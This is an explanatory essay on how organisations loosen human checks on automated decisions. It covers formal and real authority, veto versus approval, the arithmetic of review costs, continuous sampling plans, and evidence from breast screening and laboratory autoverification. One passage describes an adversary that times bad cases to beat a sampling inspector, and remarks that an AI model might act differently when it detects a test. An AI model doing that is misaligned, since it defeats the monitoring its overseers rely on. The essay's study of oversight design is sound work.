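# How institutions reassign human decision authority once an automated system is trusted

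## What does it mean to move a decision from a person to a machine?

Banks, hospitals, armies, online platforms and software companies use automated systems to help decide individual cases, such as whether to grant a loan, call a patient back after a scan, take down a post or accept an edit to a program. When such a system is new, a person normally checks each output before it takes effect. As the outputs prove right, the organisation checks fewer of them, or checks them faster or later, until the system is deciding cases that people used to decide. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, nearly all participants described human approval as the current default, and many expected supervision to loosen. One participant, speaking of the energy industry, expected that growing confidence would allow companies to "incrementally release the human".

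Moving a decision from a person to a machine transfers decision authority, which is the power to settle what happens in a case, including the power to stop or overrule. This authority attaches to particular actions, so whether "the machine decides" depends on which action is meant. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI systems, treats proposing, approving, executing, stopping and escalating as separate permissions, which different parties may hold. A bank's fraud software, for instance, might be allowed to freeze a card but not to close the account.

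### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Rules and job descriptions confer formal authority, but someone else can hold the real authority. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve their divisions' proposals without an examination that could change the outcome.

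Who actually decides depends on who has information. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate face a set of projects that look identical until someone investigates. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she prefers, so she has real as well as formal authority. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his proposal, because choosing blindly could leave her with something worse. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The subordinate therefore decides in (1 − E) × e of cases. If the superior is informed in one case in ten and the subordinate in nine in ten, she decides 10% of cases and he decides 81%, though she has formal authority over all of them.

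The superior in this model accepts the proposal because that is her best move given what she knows. Aghion and Tirole were mainly interested in incentives, since a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less work into his proposals, but the division of control does not depend on the subordinate having ambitions. A scoring system that has processed a file its supervisor has not read is in the same position as the subordinate. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies the distinction to AI tools for managers, places the transfer before the sign-off, since a system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers keep formal approval.

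A dispute over credit scores brought the same problem to court. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan and sends the score to lenders. A woman whom a lender had turned down asked the agency to explain her score. SCHUFA outlined its method in broad terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that its clients made the actual decisions. Formally they did, but the German court that heard her case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), ruled that where a lender "draws strongly" on such a score, calculating it already counts as an automated decision under EU data protection law. The judges were concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation and the bank would generally be unable to give one. The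 ruling applies only to scores on which lenders rely heavily.

Outside a courtroom, real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggested counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, with a correction for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. With machines, the count has a different weakness, because a low rate of overruling could mean either that the system is accurate or that nobody is checking it. In 2017, Durham's police force in England introduced a tool called HART to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending, but left the final decision to officers. The European Data Protection Supervisor reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that officers frequently followed the tool's recommendation, and interprets this as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. That may be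 right, but to establish it one would also need to know what officers did when the tool was wrong.

### Three roles for the person

Discussions of automation usually describe the person as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but people now use these phrases loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that "human in the loop" covers both a worker who labels training examples for a learning system and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose sorting the roles by cause and effect instead.

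An approval layer is a point in a process where a person must approve each case before the action goes ahead. Without her approval, no decision takes effect, however routine that approval has become.

Baum and Laux call a supervisor with a veto a switch. The system acts by default, and the supervisor can redirect or halt it. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, lists ten levels of automation, including neighbouring levels for a system that acts "upon user approval" and one that gives the user "a limited time to veto". Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between those two levels. If she is called away from her desk, a veto rule lets every decision through, whereas an approval rule would hold them until she returned.

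In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred automation that waits for their consent, most often citing control as the reason. High time pressure, high workload and low stakes shifted their preference towards automation that can act on its own. These are stated preferences, so they don't show which arrangement is safer. But heavy workloads and low stakes per case are also typical of the office work that organisations automate.

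The remaining role is after-the-fact review, in which a person checks decisions that have already taken effect and has the option of undoing them. Baum and Laux distinguish this from a veto by whether a person can step in before the output takes effect, however long the check takes. An office that holds its decisions overnight and releases them after a morning check still has a veto. Once decisions take effect, a reviewer can improve future ones and perhaps repair past ones. Aghion and Tirole call this arrangement contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior evaluates the decision later, reversing it only when the loss from letting it stand exceeds the cost of reversal. If recovering a wrong payment takes $80 of staff time, a wrong payment of $50 stands even after a reviewer finds it. Some actions, such as a missile launch, cannot be reversed at all.

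None of these roles guarantees that the person can do the job. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* counts approval as substantive only when the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and has real power to overrule or escalate. Baum and Laux add that a well-prepared supervisor with a veto may protect people better than an approver who clicks through every case. Sometimes people also lack the formal right to intervene. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

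### Ways to relax a check

Organisations usually loosen a human check rather than abolish it all at once. They can do this in at least six ways, each illustrated here with an invented example.

- Drop a second reader. Two clerks used to read every insurance claim independently; now one clerk reads it next to the software's assessment.
- Raise the risk threshold, the score below which a case passes without a person. A bank used to send every transfer scoring above 20 out of 100 to an analyst, and now sends only those above 40.
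- Replace full review with sampling review, in which people check only a chosen share of decisions. A tax office that examined every refund now examines one in fifty.
- Flip the default. A purchase order used to wait for a manager's approval; now it goes out at five o'clock unless the manager stops it.
- Allow less time per case. A content moderator's target rises from 30 posts an hour to 120, which cuts two minutes per post to thirty seconds.
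- Keep the volume and cut the reviewers. A permit office shrinks from ten officers to five while applications arrive at the same rate.

These changes let different mistakes through. A risk threshold sends people only the cases that the system scores as doubtful, so no one reviews an error with a low risk score. A random sample can catch such errors, but only in the share of cases it covers. Flipping a default leaves a person nominally responsible for every case, but a case now counts as approved if she says nothing. The last two changes keep the procedure the same but reduce what a reviewer can learn about each file, the quantity that Aghion and Tirole call E. They list overload and urgency among the conditions that pass real authority down to subordinates, and write that a superior with too many matters on her desk "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects".

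### Declared and undeclared reassignment

Authority can move through declared reassignment, in which somebody changes a rule and signs the change. In a checklist, the EDPS (2026) recommends that the oversight around it be clearly defined, properly documented and proportionate to the risk, with more formal and robust procedures where an automated decision could seriously affect people's rights. A declared change records the date and who was responsible, and usually a reason that someone can later test against results.

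In undeclared reassignment, the rule stays the same while practice moves away from it. The organisational scholar and army officer Snook, in *Friendly Fire*, called this pattern practical drift, the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He developed the idea to explain how two US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people on board. Investigators spent almost two years on the case with nearly unlimited resources and found no single culprit. Snook was writing about people and their procedures, and this drift can happen without a handover to a trusted machine. People take shortcuts to save time, nothing bad happens, and the shortcuts become normal through repetition. Leemann (2011), in *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, partly blames the rules themselves, because people follow procedures less closely when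 they are too strict.

An undeclared transfer of authority can be deliberate. Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who builds a reputation for intervening only in important matters. They distinguish this from rubber-stamping, since she gives up a power she could have used. Her written powers stay the same in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the rule book will notice neither. Somebody has to alter a setting to raise a threshold or flip a default, but the minutes given to each case can shrink without anybody deciding that they should.

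### A worked example

A hypothetical city office pays emergency hardship grants. It receives 1,000 applications a day, and software recommends paying or refusing each one. Each day, 30 recommendations are wrong, and an officer who examines a wrong one recognises the error four times out of five.

At the start, ten officers approve every case. With seven working hours each, they have about four minutes per application. They catch 24 of the 30 errors before any payment or refusal goes out, and miss the other 6.

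After a good year the office introduces a risk threshold. The software flags 150 applications a day for an officer, and the other 850 take effect at once. Suppose that 20 of the 30 errors are among the flagged cases and officers catch 16 of them. Then 14 errors take effect, including 10 that no officer sees. Extra time per flagged case may help officers catch the other 4, but not those 10. Whether this is worse than full approval depends on how many errors officers caught when they had to approve all 1,000 applications. If they hurried and caught only half, 15 errors would have taken effect, one more than with the threshold.

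After another good year, the office drops the flags. All 1,000 decisions now take effect immediately, and an officer reviews a random 2%, or 20 cases, the next morning. That sample contains 0.6 errors on average, so the officer finds roughly one error every two days.

| Arrangement | Cases a person sees before they take effect | Who can still stop a bad decision, and when | Errors that take effect each day |
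|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval | 1,000 | An officer, in every case, beforehand | 6 |
| Review of flagged cases | 150 | An officer, beforehand, in flagged cases only | 14 |
| 2% sample | 0 | Nobody beforehand; an officer can try to undo sampled errors the next day | 30 |

Under the last two arrangements, the office's manager can still lower the threshold or suspend the software, which protects future applicants but not those whose cases have already been decided. Applicants can complain, though someone who received a grant by mistake has little reason to. The sample is mainly useful for monitoring the software. Over 20 working days it covers 400 cases, in which officers would expect to recognise about 10 errors. If the software's error rate doubled, they would find about 19, which is enough to raise suspicion, but by then 20,000 decisions would have taken effect, about 1,200 of them wrong.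 Holding each day's decisions until the morning check would restore a veto over the 20 sampled cases but not over the other 980.

The city made both changes openly. It could have achieved a similar result without changing its written procedures, by keeping the rule that an officer approves every application and letting the team shrink from ten officers to two. Officers would then have about 50 seconds for each application, and they would still sign every grant.

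## When does it pay to drop a human check, and how much evidence does that take?

A human check is worth keeping as long as it prevents more loss than it causes. Let p be the share of machine decisions that are wrong, d the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, and L the loss from an error that takes effect. The check then prevents an average loss of p × d × L per case. The loss it causes includes the reviewer's time, the delay, and the harm done when a reviewer overturns a correct decision.

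In a hypothetical payments office, software gets 1% of cases wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors. Each uncaught error costs $2,000, and each review costs $15. Review prevents an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $10 in losses per case, less than it costs, so on these figures the office should drop it. Review would save money if the error rate rose above 1.5%, if reviewers caught more than 75% of errors, or if the average loss exceeded $3,000.

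Now suppose that one error in a thousand costs $2 million. The average loss per error roughly doubles to $4,000 and the check saves about $20, so the office should keep it. But such an error occurs only about once in 100,000 cases. If the office estimates L from its last 10,000 cases, there is a 90% chance that none of them contained one. In that case, the office will wrongly conclude that the check loses money.

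### Which cases to check

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives nearly the same rule for software that reads financial documents. Review pays when the software's error rate exceeds r + c/L, where r is the error rate after review, c is the cost of a review and L is the cost of an error. If reviewers leave as many errors as the software makes, because they miss some and introduce others, review does not pay even when it is free. The rule also implies that one confidence threshold will rarely suit every field on a form, since a misread payment amount usually costs more than a misread postcode.

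When reviewers are scarce, it makes sense to send them the cases where review is expected to save the most. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that, under this policy, each extra review saves no more than the one before. An organisation that cuts its least valuable reviews first should therefore lose little initially, provided it can estimate the savings correctly.

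The cost rule treats cases as separate, and so recommends checking either all cases of a given kind or none. That is too simple for an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions with software tools, because one unreviewed mistake can feed into the next action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the harm per unreviewed action rise with a, the share of actions that nobody reviews. If h is the harm from an isolated unreviewed action and β measures how strongly errors spread, the average cost per action is:

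(1 − a) × c + a × h × (1 + β × a)

When errors don't spread (β = 0), the cheapest policy is to review everything or nothing. When errors do spread and h is below the review cost c, reviewing only some actions can be cheapest. In a worked example where h is a third of c, the cheapest policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. The model is conceptual, so the finding that partial review can be cheapest matters more than the exact percentage.

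*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested whether an AI reviewer would weigh checks against missed errors in this way. The experimenters told a Claude Sonnet model how often drafts contained errors, and set penalties for checks and missed errors so that checking every line was worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5%. In almost every review, the model checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near that rate. It followed the rule only roughly, because partial checks would have had some value. It also had an advantage over organisations, which are not told their error rate.

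### What a clean record proves

An organisation has to estimate the system's error rate, p, from the logged outcomes of its past decisions. If people check n independent cases, the chance that they find no errors is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence when no errors are found.

A run of 300 cases without an error supports a claim that the error rate is below 1%, because a system with a true error rate of exactly 1% would produce such a run only 4.9% of the time. To support a limit of 1 in 100,000, an organisation needs about 300,000 cases without an error. If the record contains one error, supporting the 1% limit takes about 475 cases instead of 300.

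This bound and the cost rule together determine how much evidence a decision needs. The office can drop its check once it knows that p is below c / (d × L). A record of n clean cases shows that p is below 3/n, so the office needs more than 3 × d × L / c clean cases. With a $2,000 loss per error, 50% detection and a $15 review, that is 200 cases. With a $2 million loss per error, it is 200,000. At 20 checked cases a day, the office would collect the first record in two weeks and the second in about 40 years.

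These figures assume that someone knows which cases were right. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, 300 apparently clean cases support an upper bound of 2% on the error rate, and a bound of 1% takes 600 cases. An office can make this correction only if it has measured d, the share of errors its reviewers catch. It could do so by planting known errors among the files and counting how many the reviewers find.

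### Dodge's sampling plan

The 3/n bound describes a record at one moment, but an organisation also needs to know when to start checking again. Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a procedure for this in 1943. He designed it for factory lines, and it works for any stream of cases that an inspector can classify as good or defective. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) and a later survey, Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describe the same steps:

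1. Inspect every case until i cases in a row are free of defects.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f of cases.
3. At the first defect, go back to inspecting every case.

Consider i = 100 and f = 10%, and assume that inspectors catch and correct every defect they look at. A spell of full inspection lasts (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p × (1 − p)^i) cases on average. A spell of sampling lasts 1 / (f × p) cases, of which inspectors see a fraction f. Dividing the cases that inspectors see by all cases gives the share inspected in the long run:

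f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^i)

| | Error rate 0.5% | Error rate 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Average spell of full inspection | 130 cases | 668 cases |
| Average spell of sampling | 2,000 cases | 333 cases |
| Cases inspected during that sampling | 200 | 33 |
| Share of all cases inspected | 15.5% | 70% |
| Errors that get through, per 1,000 cases | 4.2 | 9.0 |

Inspectors thus see about 15% of cases when the error rate is 0.5% and about 70% when it is 3%. Although the error rate is six times as high, only about twice as many errors get through. With these settings, at most about 11 errors per 1,000 cases get through if the error rate is steady. The most get through at an error rate of around 2%, which is high enough to matter but low enough that the line still spends much of its time on sampling.

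The plan is much weaker if inspectors miss errors. If they recognised only half of them, they would measure a 3% error rate as 1.5%. They would then inspect about a third of cases instead of 70%, and about 25 errors per 1,000 cases would get through.

Sampling also reacts slowly when errors are infrequent. If the error rate jumps to 3% during sampling, an average of 333 cases pass before an inspector finds an error. Those cases contain about ten errors, nine of which nobody catches.

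Hryniewicz considers the return to full inspection after a single defect the plan's weakest point, because frequent switching causes organisational problems. In 1951, Dodge and a colleague published a version that returns to full inspection only if a second defect follows soon after the first. A plan from 1955 has several levels, and inspection becomes less frequent as the record improves. The 1955 plan is an early form of staged delegation, which gives a system more authority in steps, each conditional on evidence from the step before.

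All of these versions need spare inspectors, because going from a 10% sample to full inspection multiplies the work by ten. An office that has already reassigned its inspectors cannot do this.

### How control affects effort

How carefully people check depends partly on whether their findings can change anything, but the cost rule and Dodge's plan both treat the reviewer's performance as fixed. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate benefits from investigating projects only when his superior has not informed herself, so he investigates less as she investigates more.

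A simple version shows how large the effect can be. The subordinate is informed with probability e and the superior with probability E. If his cost of effort is e²/2, measured in units of what his favourite project is worth to him, he chooses e = 1 − E. When she is informed in 10% of cases, he is informed in 90%, and at least one of them is informed in 91%. If she raises her share to 50%, his falls to 50%, and at least one of them is informed in 75% of cases.

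Closer control has left the organisation less well informed, but the superior can still benefit if her interests differ enough from her subordinate's. With these numbers, she gains only if his favourite project is worth less than about 71% as much to her as her own favourite, before counting the cost of her extra effort.

Software doesn't become less motivated when people overrule it, so this argument applies to automation mainly through the people who work with the software. In a 2020 model by Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, an organisation gives authority to either a person or an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the organisation wants, but the person can put in effort to learn more about the options, and has less reason to do so if the AI will decide. An organisation that needs this effort may do better to leave the person in charge, and may even choose to invest less in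 the AI's reliability.

Stanford Graduate School of Business's (2020) account of the model likens the danger to falling asleep at the wheel. In it, Athey concludes that organisations "need to change the way they motivate people" when AI does part of their jobs.

In the payments office, the detection rate d may therefore fall as the software improves or gains authority. If it drops from 50% to 20%, the check saves $4 per case instead of $10 and looks like a clear candidate for removal. But the savings would have fallen partly because reviewers had stopped looking, which better incentives might correct. Both models are theoretical, so they give the direction of the effect but not its size in any real office.

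### Rules for releasing cases without review

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, give a procedure for deciding when an AI's answer can be released without a person reading it. One AI model writes an answer and another scores it. If the score is too low, the first model revises the answer, up to a fixed number of attempts. The organisation has to decide what score is high enough for release. Before deployment, experts judge a number of the answers that would have passed, and a statistical test approves only those release rules whose error rate is convincingly below a chosen tolerance. The method then picks the approved rule that appears to automate the most work. If the test approves none, every task goes to a person.

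Cho and Sun prove that the selected rule has a chosen probability, such as 90%, of keeping errors among released answers within the tolerance. They assume that the AI system stays fixed, tasks are independent draws from the same population, and the experts' judgments are correct. The proof does not require the AI's scores to be reliable.

One test of the method used 8,495 questions about financial reports, with a tolerance of 5% and 90% confidence. With 1,000 expert judgments, the method approved nothing in 27 of 30 repetitions and automated an average of 2.5% of questions. With 5,000 judgments, that average rose to 24.2%, and about 1.2% of released answers were wrong. Simpler rules, which released an answer after three or five consecutive scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95, automated 77% to 87% of questions but had error rates of 5.7% to 8.2%.

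With 5,000 expert judgments instead of 1,000, the organisation could prove more about the AI system, although the system had not improved. The rule that usually won accepted only answers with the maximum score, which covered a quarter of the questions, so only some of the judgments provided evidence about that rule.

An institution needs more evidence when the true error rate is close to the tolerance. The required number of judgments grows with one over the square of the gap between the two, and Cho and Sun prove that no other method can avoid this. In a simulation, a gap of five percentage points took 600 judgments and a gap of one point took 16,300. On a subset of hard questions, 800 judgments were too few to approve any rule at the 5% tolerance, although the best rule was wrong only 1.5% of the time.

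The savings can also take a while to arrive. If judging a pilot answer takes as long as handling a task, an organisation that makes 5,000 judgments recovers the time only after about 20,700 tasks at 24.2% automation. The case study also used benchmark answers, corrected with the help of an AI tool and a researcher, in place of an organisation's own experts. The guarantee doesn't weight errors by severity, so a released answer that costs $2 million counts the same as one that costs $20.

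*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adjusts the amount of human review during deployment, without assuming that the system stays fixed. People review every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold and a random sample of those above it. An error found in the random sample raises the threshold sharply, because many others probably went unseen. An error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. With 5% of decisions above the threshold sampled and a target of letting 10% of errors through, the upward step is 170 times as large as the downward one.

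The guarantee holds even if the inputs change or an adversary picks them. It applies to the share of all errors that escape review, whereas Cho and Sun limit the error rate among released answers. In tests on screening harmful AI responses, annotating interviews and labelling data, the escape rates stayed close to their targets, though some were slightly above.

Gibbs and colleagues assume that the auditor is always right, which is hard to ensure in practice, and their main guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With a 5% spot-check rate and a step size of 0.1, the actual escape rate can differ from the target by up to 30 divided by the number of errors. Getting that difference down to one percentage point takes 3,000 errors, or three million decisions for a system that errs once in 1,000. Gibbs and colleagues also offer a variant that handles rare errors better by limiting escaped errors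 as a share of all decisions.

### Bayesian delegation

A Bayesian approach starts from a prior belief about the system and revises it with each result. Suppose an office's experience with similar software suggests an error rate of about 2%, and it gives that experience the same weight as 50 checked cases. After 300 clean cases, its estimate falls to about 0.3%. Good prior information lets an organisation hand over authority sooner, but the organisation can do so too early if the earlier software was not really similar.

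In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, Dixon (2026) applies this idea to investment decisions. At each step, an AI makes one recommendation and an established process, which the organisation has validated independently, makes another. The decision is a weighted average of the two, and the AI's weight is its share of authority. The policy that sets this weight keeps a running estimate of which hidden state the market is in. It gives the AI less weight when that estimate is uncertain, has just shifted sharply, or points to a state with large losses. A change in the AI's stated confidence alone does not affect the weight.

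Dixon ran 500 simulations for each of four kinds of AI. The figures are average annual growth of the portfolio.

| Simulated AI | Established process alone | AI alone | Dixon's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Good at first, then failing | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy works like insurance. With the failing AI, it cut the average worst fall in the portfolio from 35% to 12.5%, though ignoring the AI would have been better still. With the perfect AI, it reduced growth by nearly three percentage points a year.

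Dixon also compared the policy with five simpler ones. A rule that pulled decisions back towards the established process scored best when the AI was persistently poor. Dixon's policy scored best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. However, the scoring used the kind of governance objective that the policy is built to maximise. The policy's average rank on risk-adjusted investment return only tied with that of a plain confidence threshold.

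The evidence comes from simulated markets and a replay of historical data, not from an organisation that ran the policy live. The blending also suits portfolios better than most casework, because a fund can hold 60% of what an AI recommends but an office can't carry out 60% of a decision to refuse a grant.

### What breaks the arithmetic

Most of these calculations rely on what quality engineers call statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define it to mean that every item has the same probability of being defective, independently of the others. Automated decisions can violate both conditions.

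A system's clean record covers only the cases it has already handled. If applicants, products or fraud methods change, the error rate can rise while the record still looks good. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) estimates how long a system can run unattended by dividing its safety margin by the rate at which it deteriorates. For example, a system that is right 96% of the time, must stay above 93%, and loses a quarter of a percentage point each month can run for about a year. But measuring that rate takes continued checking, and a new model version can use up the whole margin in one day.

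The 3/n bound applies only to independent cases. Suppose 300 clean cases came in ten batches of 30, and all the cases in a batch used the same template and would have succeeded or failed together. The office then has ten independent observations, and the upper limit on its error rate is 26% instead of 1%. Correlated errors also weaken layered checks. Two independent reviewers who each catch half the errors catch 75% between them, but if both miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. In Azevedo's simulations of workflows where several steps draw on a shared source, average quality barely changed, but quality at the final step dropped by 29% when that source failed.

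**Adversaries.** Dodge's figures depend on errors arriving regardless of who is looking. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without that assumption, though a different one. Hryniewicz reports that the worst case was later described as an "evil demon" that knows the stage of inspection and tries to outsmart the inspector. With i = 100 and f = 10%, the demon sends 100 good cases to end full inspection, and then only bad ones. Inspectors now check one case in ten, so on average nine bad cases get through before they catch one. That is nine of 110 cases, or 8.2%, compared with a limit of about 1.1% for a steady process. Fraudsters who learn a bank's review threshold can behave in a similar way, as could an AI model that acts differently when it detects a test.

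The error guarantee from Gibbs and colleagues still holds against an adversary, but the savings in human review may disappear. If wrong decisions can receive the highest confidence score, no threshold rule is guaranteed to skip more than the target share of reviews. With a target of 10%, people would have to check 90% of cases, which is no better than choosing them at random.

The track record an organisation uses to justify removing a check often dates from when the check was in place. If the log contains only final outcomes, it mixes the system's accuracy with the reviewers' corrections, which Azevedo calls masking. In his worked example, a system is right 66.7% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, so 90% of final outcomes are right and the system appears 35% more accurate than it is. Someone relying on that log would expect a 10% error rate after the reviewers leave, but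 the actual rate would be 33%.

The office can fix this by logging what the system proposed before anyone changed it and basing the system's authority on that record. The log still won't identify errors that the reviewers missed, so the office also needs an estimate of d.

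## How has medicine given up second readers and signatures?

Medical researchers can test the removal of a check directly by randomly assigning patients to the old or new procedure and comparing the outcomes. This avoids Azevedo's masking problem, because the researchers observe how the new procedure performs instead of inferring it from corrected records. Breast screening has had such a trial, while laboratories, eye screening and prescription renewals have relied on other kinds of evidence.

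### The MASAI trial

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram, though most show no cancer. Programmes are also short of radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could identify the mammograms that need a second reader.

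The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women, half to standard double reading and half to reading with AI support. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that in the AI arm, commercial software scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the software also gave the radiologists decision support. At least one radiologist therefore still read every scan, and the software decided only whether a second one did.

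*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations in the AI arm went to a single reader. This explains most of the measured 44.2% reduction in reading workload. Standard practice takes two readings per examination. With one reading for 90% of examinations and two for the rest, the average falls to 1.1, which is 45% fewer.

The researchers first checked safety in 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both arms. From these results, the researchers concluded only that detection had not declined. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, gives the rates for all the women in the trial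 as 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, or 29% more cancers with AI support (95% confidence interval, 9% to 51%).

Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers is not always a benefit. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), the final analysis, therefore reports on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. If dropping the second reader had caused radiologists to miss dangerous tumours, many of those tumours should have appeared as interval cancers.

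| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

HealthDay (2026) reported interval cancer rates that correspond to about 82 women in one arm and 93 in the other. The difference of 11 cases could easily be chance, since a simple calculation from those counts gives a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had set out to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did. AusDoc's headline claim that AI "cuts interval cancers by 12%" is therefore too strong, and an expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes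 that the reduction was not significant. The gain in sensitivity was significant (p = 0.031), according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

AusDoc also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes and 21% fewer large tumours. These figures come from dividing about 175 interval cancers into smaller groups, so they are less certain than the main result.

Most women in the AI arm of the MASAI trial had one reader instead of two, but that reader had the software's help, and the trial can't separate the two effects. It also can't show whether readers will stay as careful after years of working this way. This is a concern because wrong AI suggestions misled radiologists in one experiment, and another study found a loss of skill among endoscopists. The evidence was also slow to arrive. The trial began enrolling women in 2021, and its final results appeared in January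 2026, by which time the supplier may have replaced the tested version of the software.

### Which screening programmes have changed their rules

Gommers and colleagues concluded that AI-supported screening "may be considered for implementation in clinical practice". Some programmes had already adopted it. Denmark's Capital Region, around Copenhagen, began sending low-risk mammograms to a single reader in 2021, before MASAI had reported any results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after AI was introduced there, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and reading workload dropped by about a third. A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the women, the radiologists or the equipment may also have changed.

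In 2023, Capio Sankt Göran, a hospital in Stockholm, replaced one of its two mammogram readers with AI. It had hosted ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists and an AI system assessed the same mammograms. The radiologists could not see the AI's results, but a case that only the AI flagged could still go to their joint discussion. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that both results met the study's standard for being no worse than double reading. Unlike MASAI, however, the study did not actually remove a reader. Two radiologists read every scan, and the researchers calculated what would have happened with fewer.

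Germany still requires two radiologists to read each screening mammogram independently. PRAIM, a German study of AI in routine screening, covered 463,094 women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. They chose when to use the software, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The study also did not test single reading. Britain opted for another trial before changing its rules. In February 2025 the government announced EDITH, which was to include nearly 700,000 women and test several AI systems in the national screening programme.

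### Autoverification in clinical laboratories

Hospital laboratories have automated many more decisions with far less publicity. Traditionally, a technologist looked at each blood test result before releasing it to the doctor who had ordered it. With autoverification, software releases any result that passes a set of written rules and holds the rest for a technologist.

A potassium test shows how the rules work. The software first checks whether the analyser raised an error flag and whether the value lies within the range the machine can measure. It then checks the sample for burst red blood cells, which leak potassium and make the result falsely high. A "delta check" compares the value with the patient's previous one, since a large jump may mean someone mixed up two tubes. Another rule looks for impossible or suspicious combinations, such as very high potassium with very low calcium, which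 suggests contamination from an additive in certain collection tubes. A result that passes every check can reach the patient's record within seconds.

*Autoverification in a Core Clinical Chemistry Laboratory at an Academic Medical Center* (Krasowski et al., 2014) describes 13 years of automatic release of test results at one hospital. The share of results released automatically rose from 40% to 99.5%, leaving technologists to examine about one in 200. Staff started with simple rules and added more elaborate ones. By the end, the software was releasing even most critical values, the results that suggest a patient may be in immediate danger. Rates were lowest for some drug-level tests that needed manual dilution. One hospital with modern analysers can't represent every laboratory, but the rise is a clear example of staff raising the threshold for human review as they gained confidence.

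Laboratories usually justify such rules by running past or artificial results through the software and checking that it holds the ones it should. The College of American Pathologists, which accredits US laboratories, requires the laboratory's director to approve the process and staff to be able to suspend it quickly.

Several checks also remain after technologists stop reading individual results. Technologists regularly run control samples with known concentrations through the analysers, and a wrong reading is a reason to stop releasing patients' results. Outside organisations also send test samples whose values the laboratory doesn't know. The laboratory can therefore keep measuring its error rate against correct answers, which an office that reviews its own past decisions usually can't do. These checks are good at finding a faulty analyser but much less useful for catching a mislabelled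 tube, because the analyser measures the blood correctly and the result is recorded for the wrong patient.

### Eye screening without a clinician's reading

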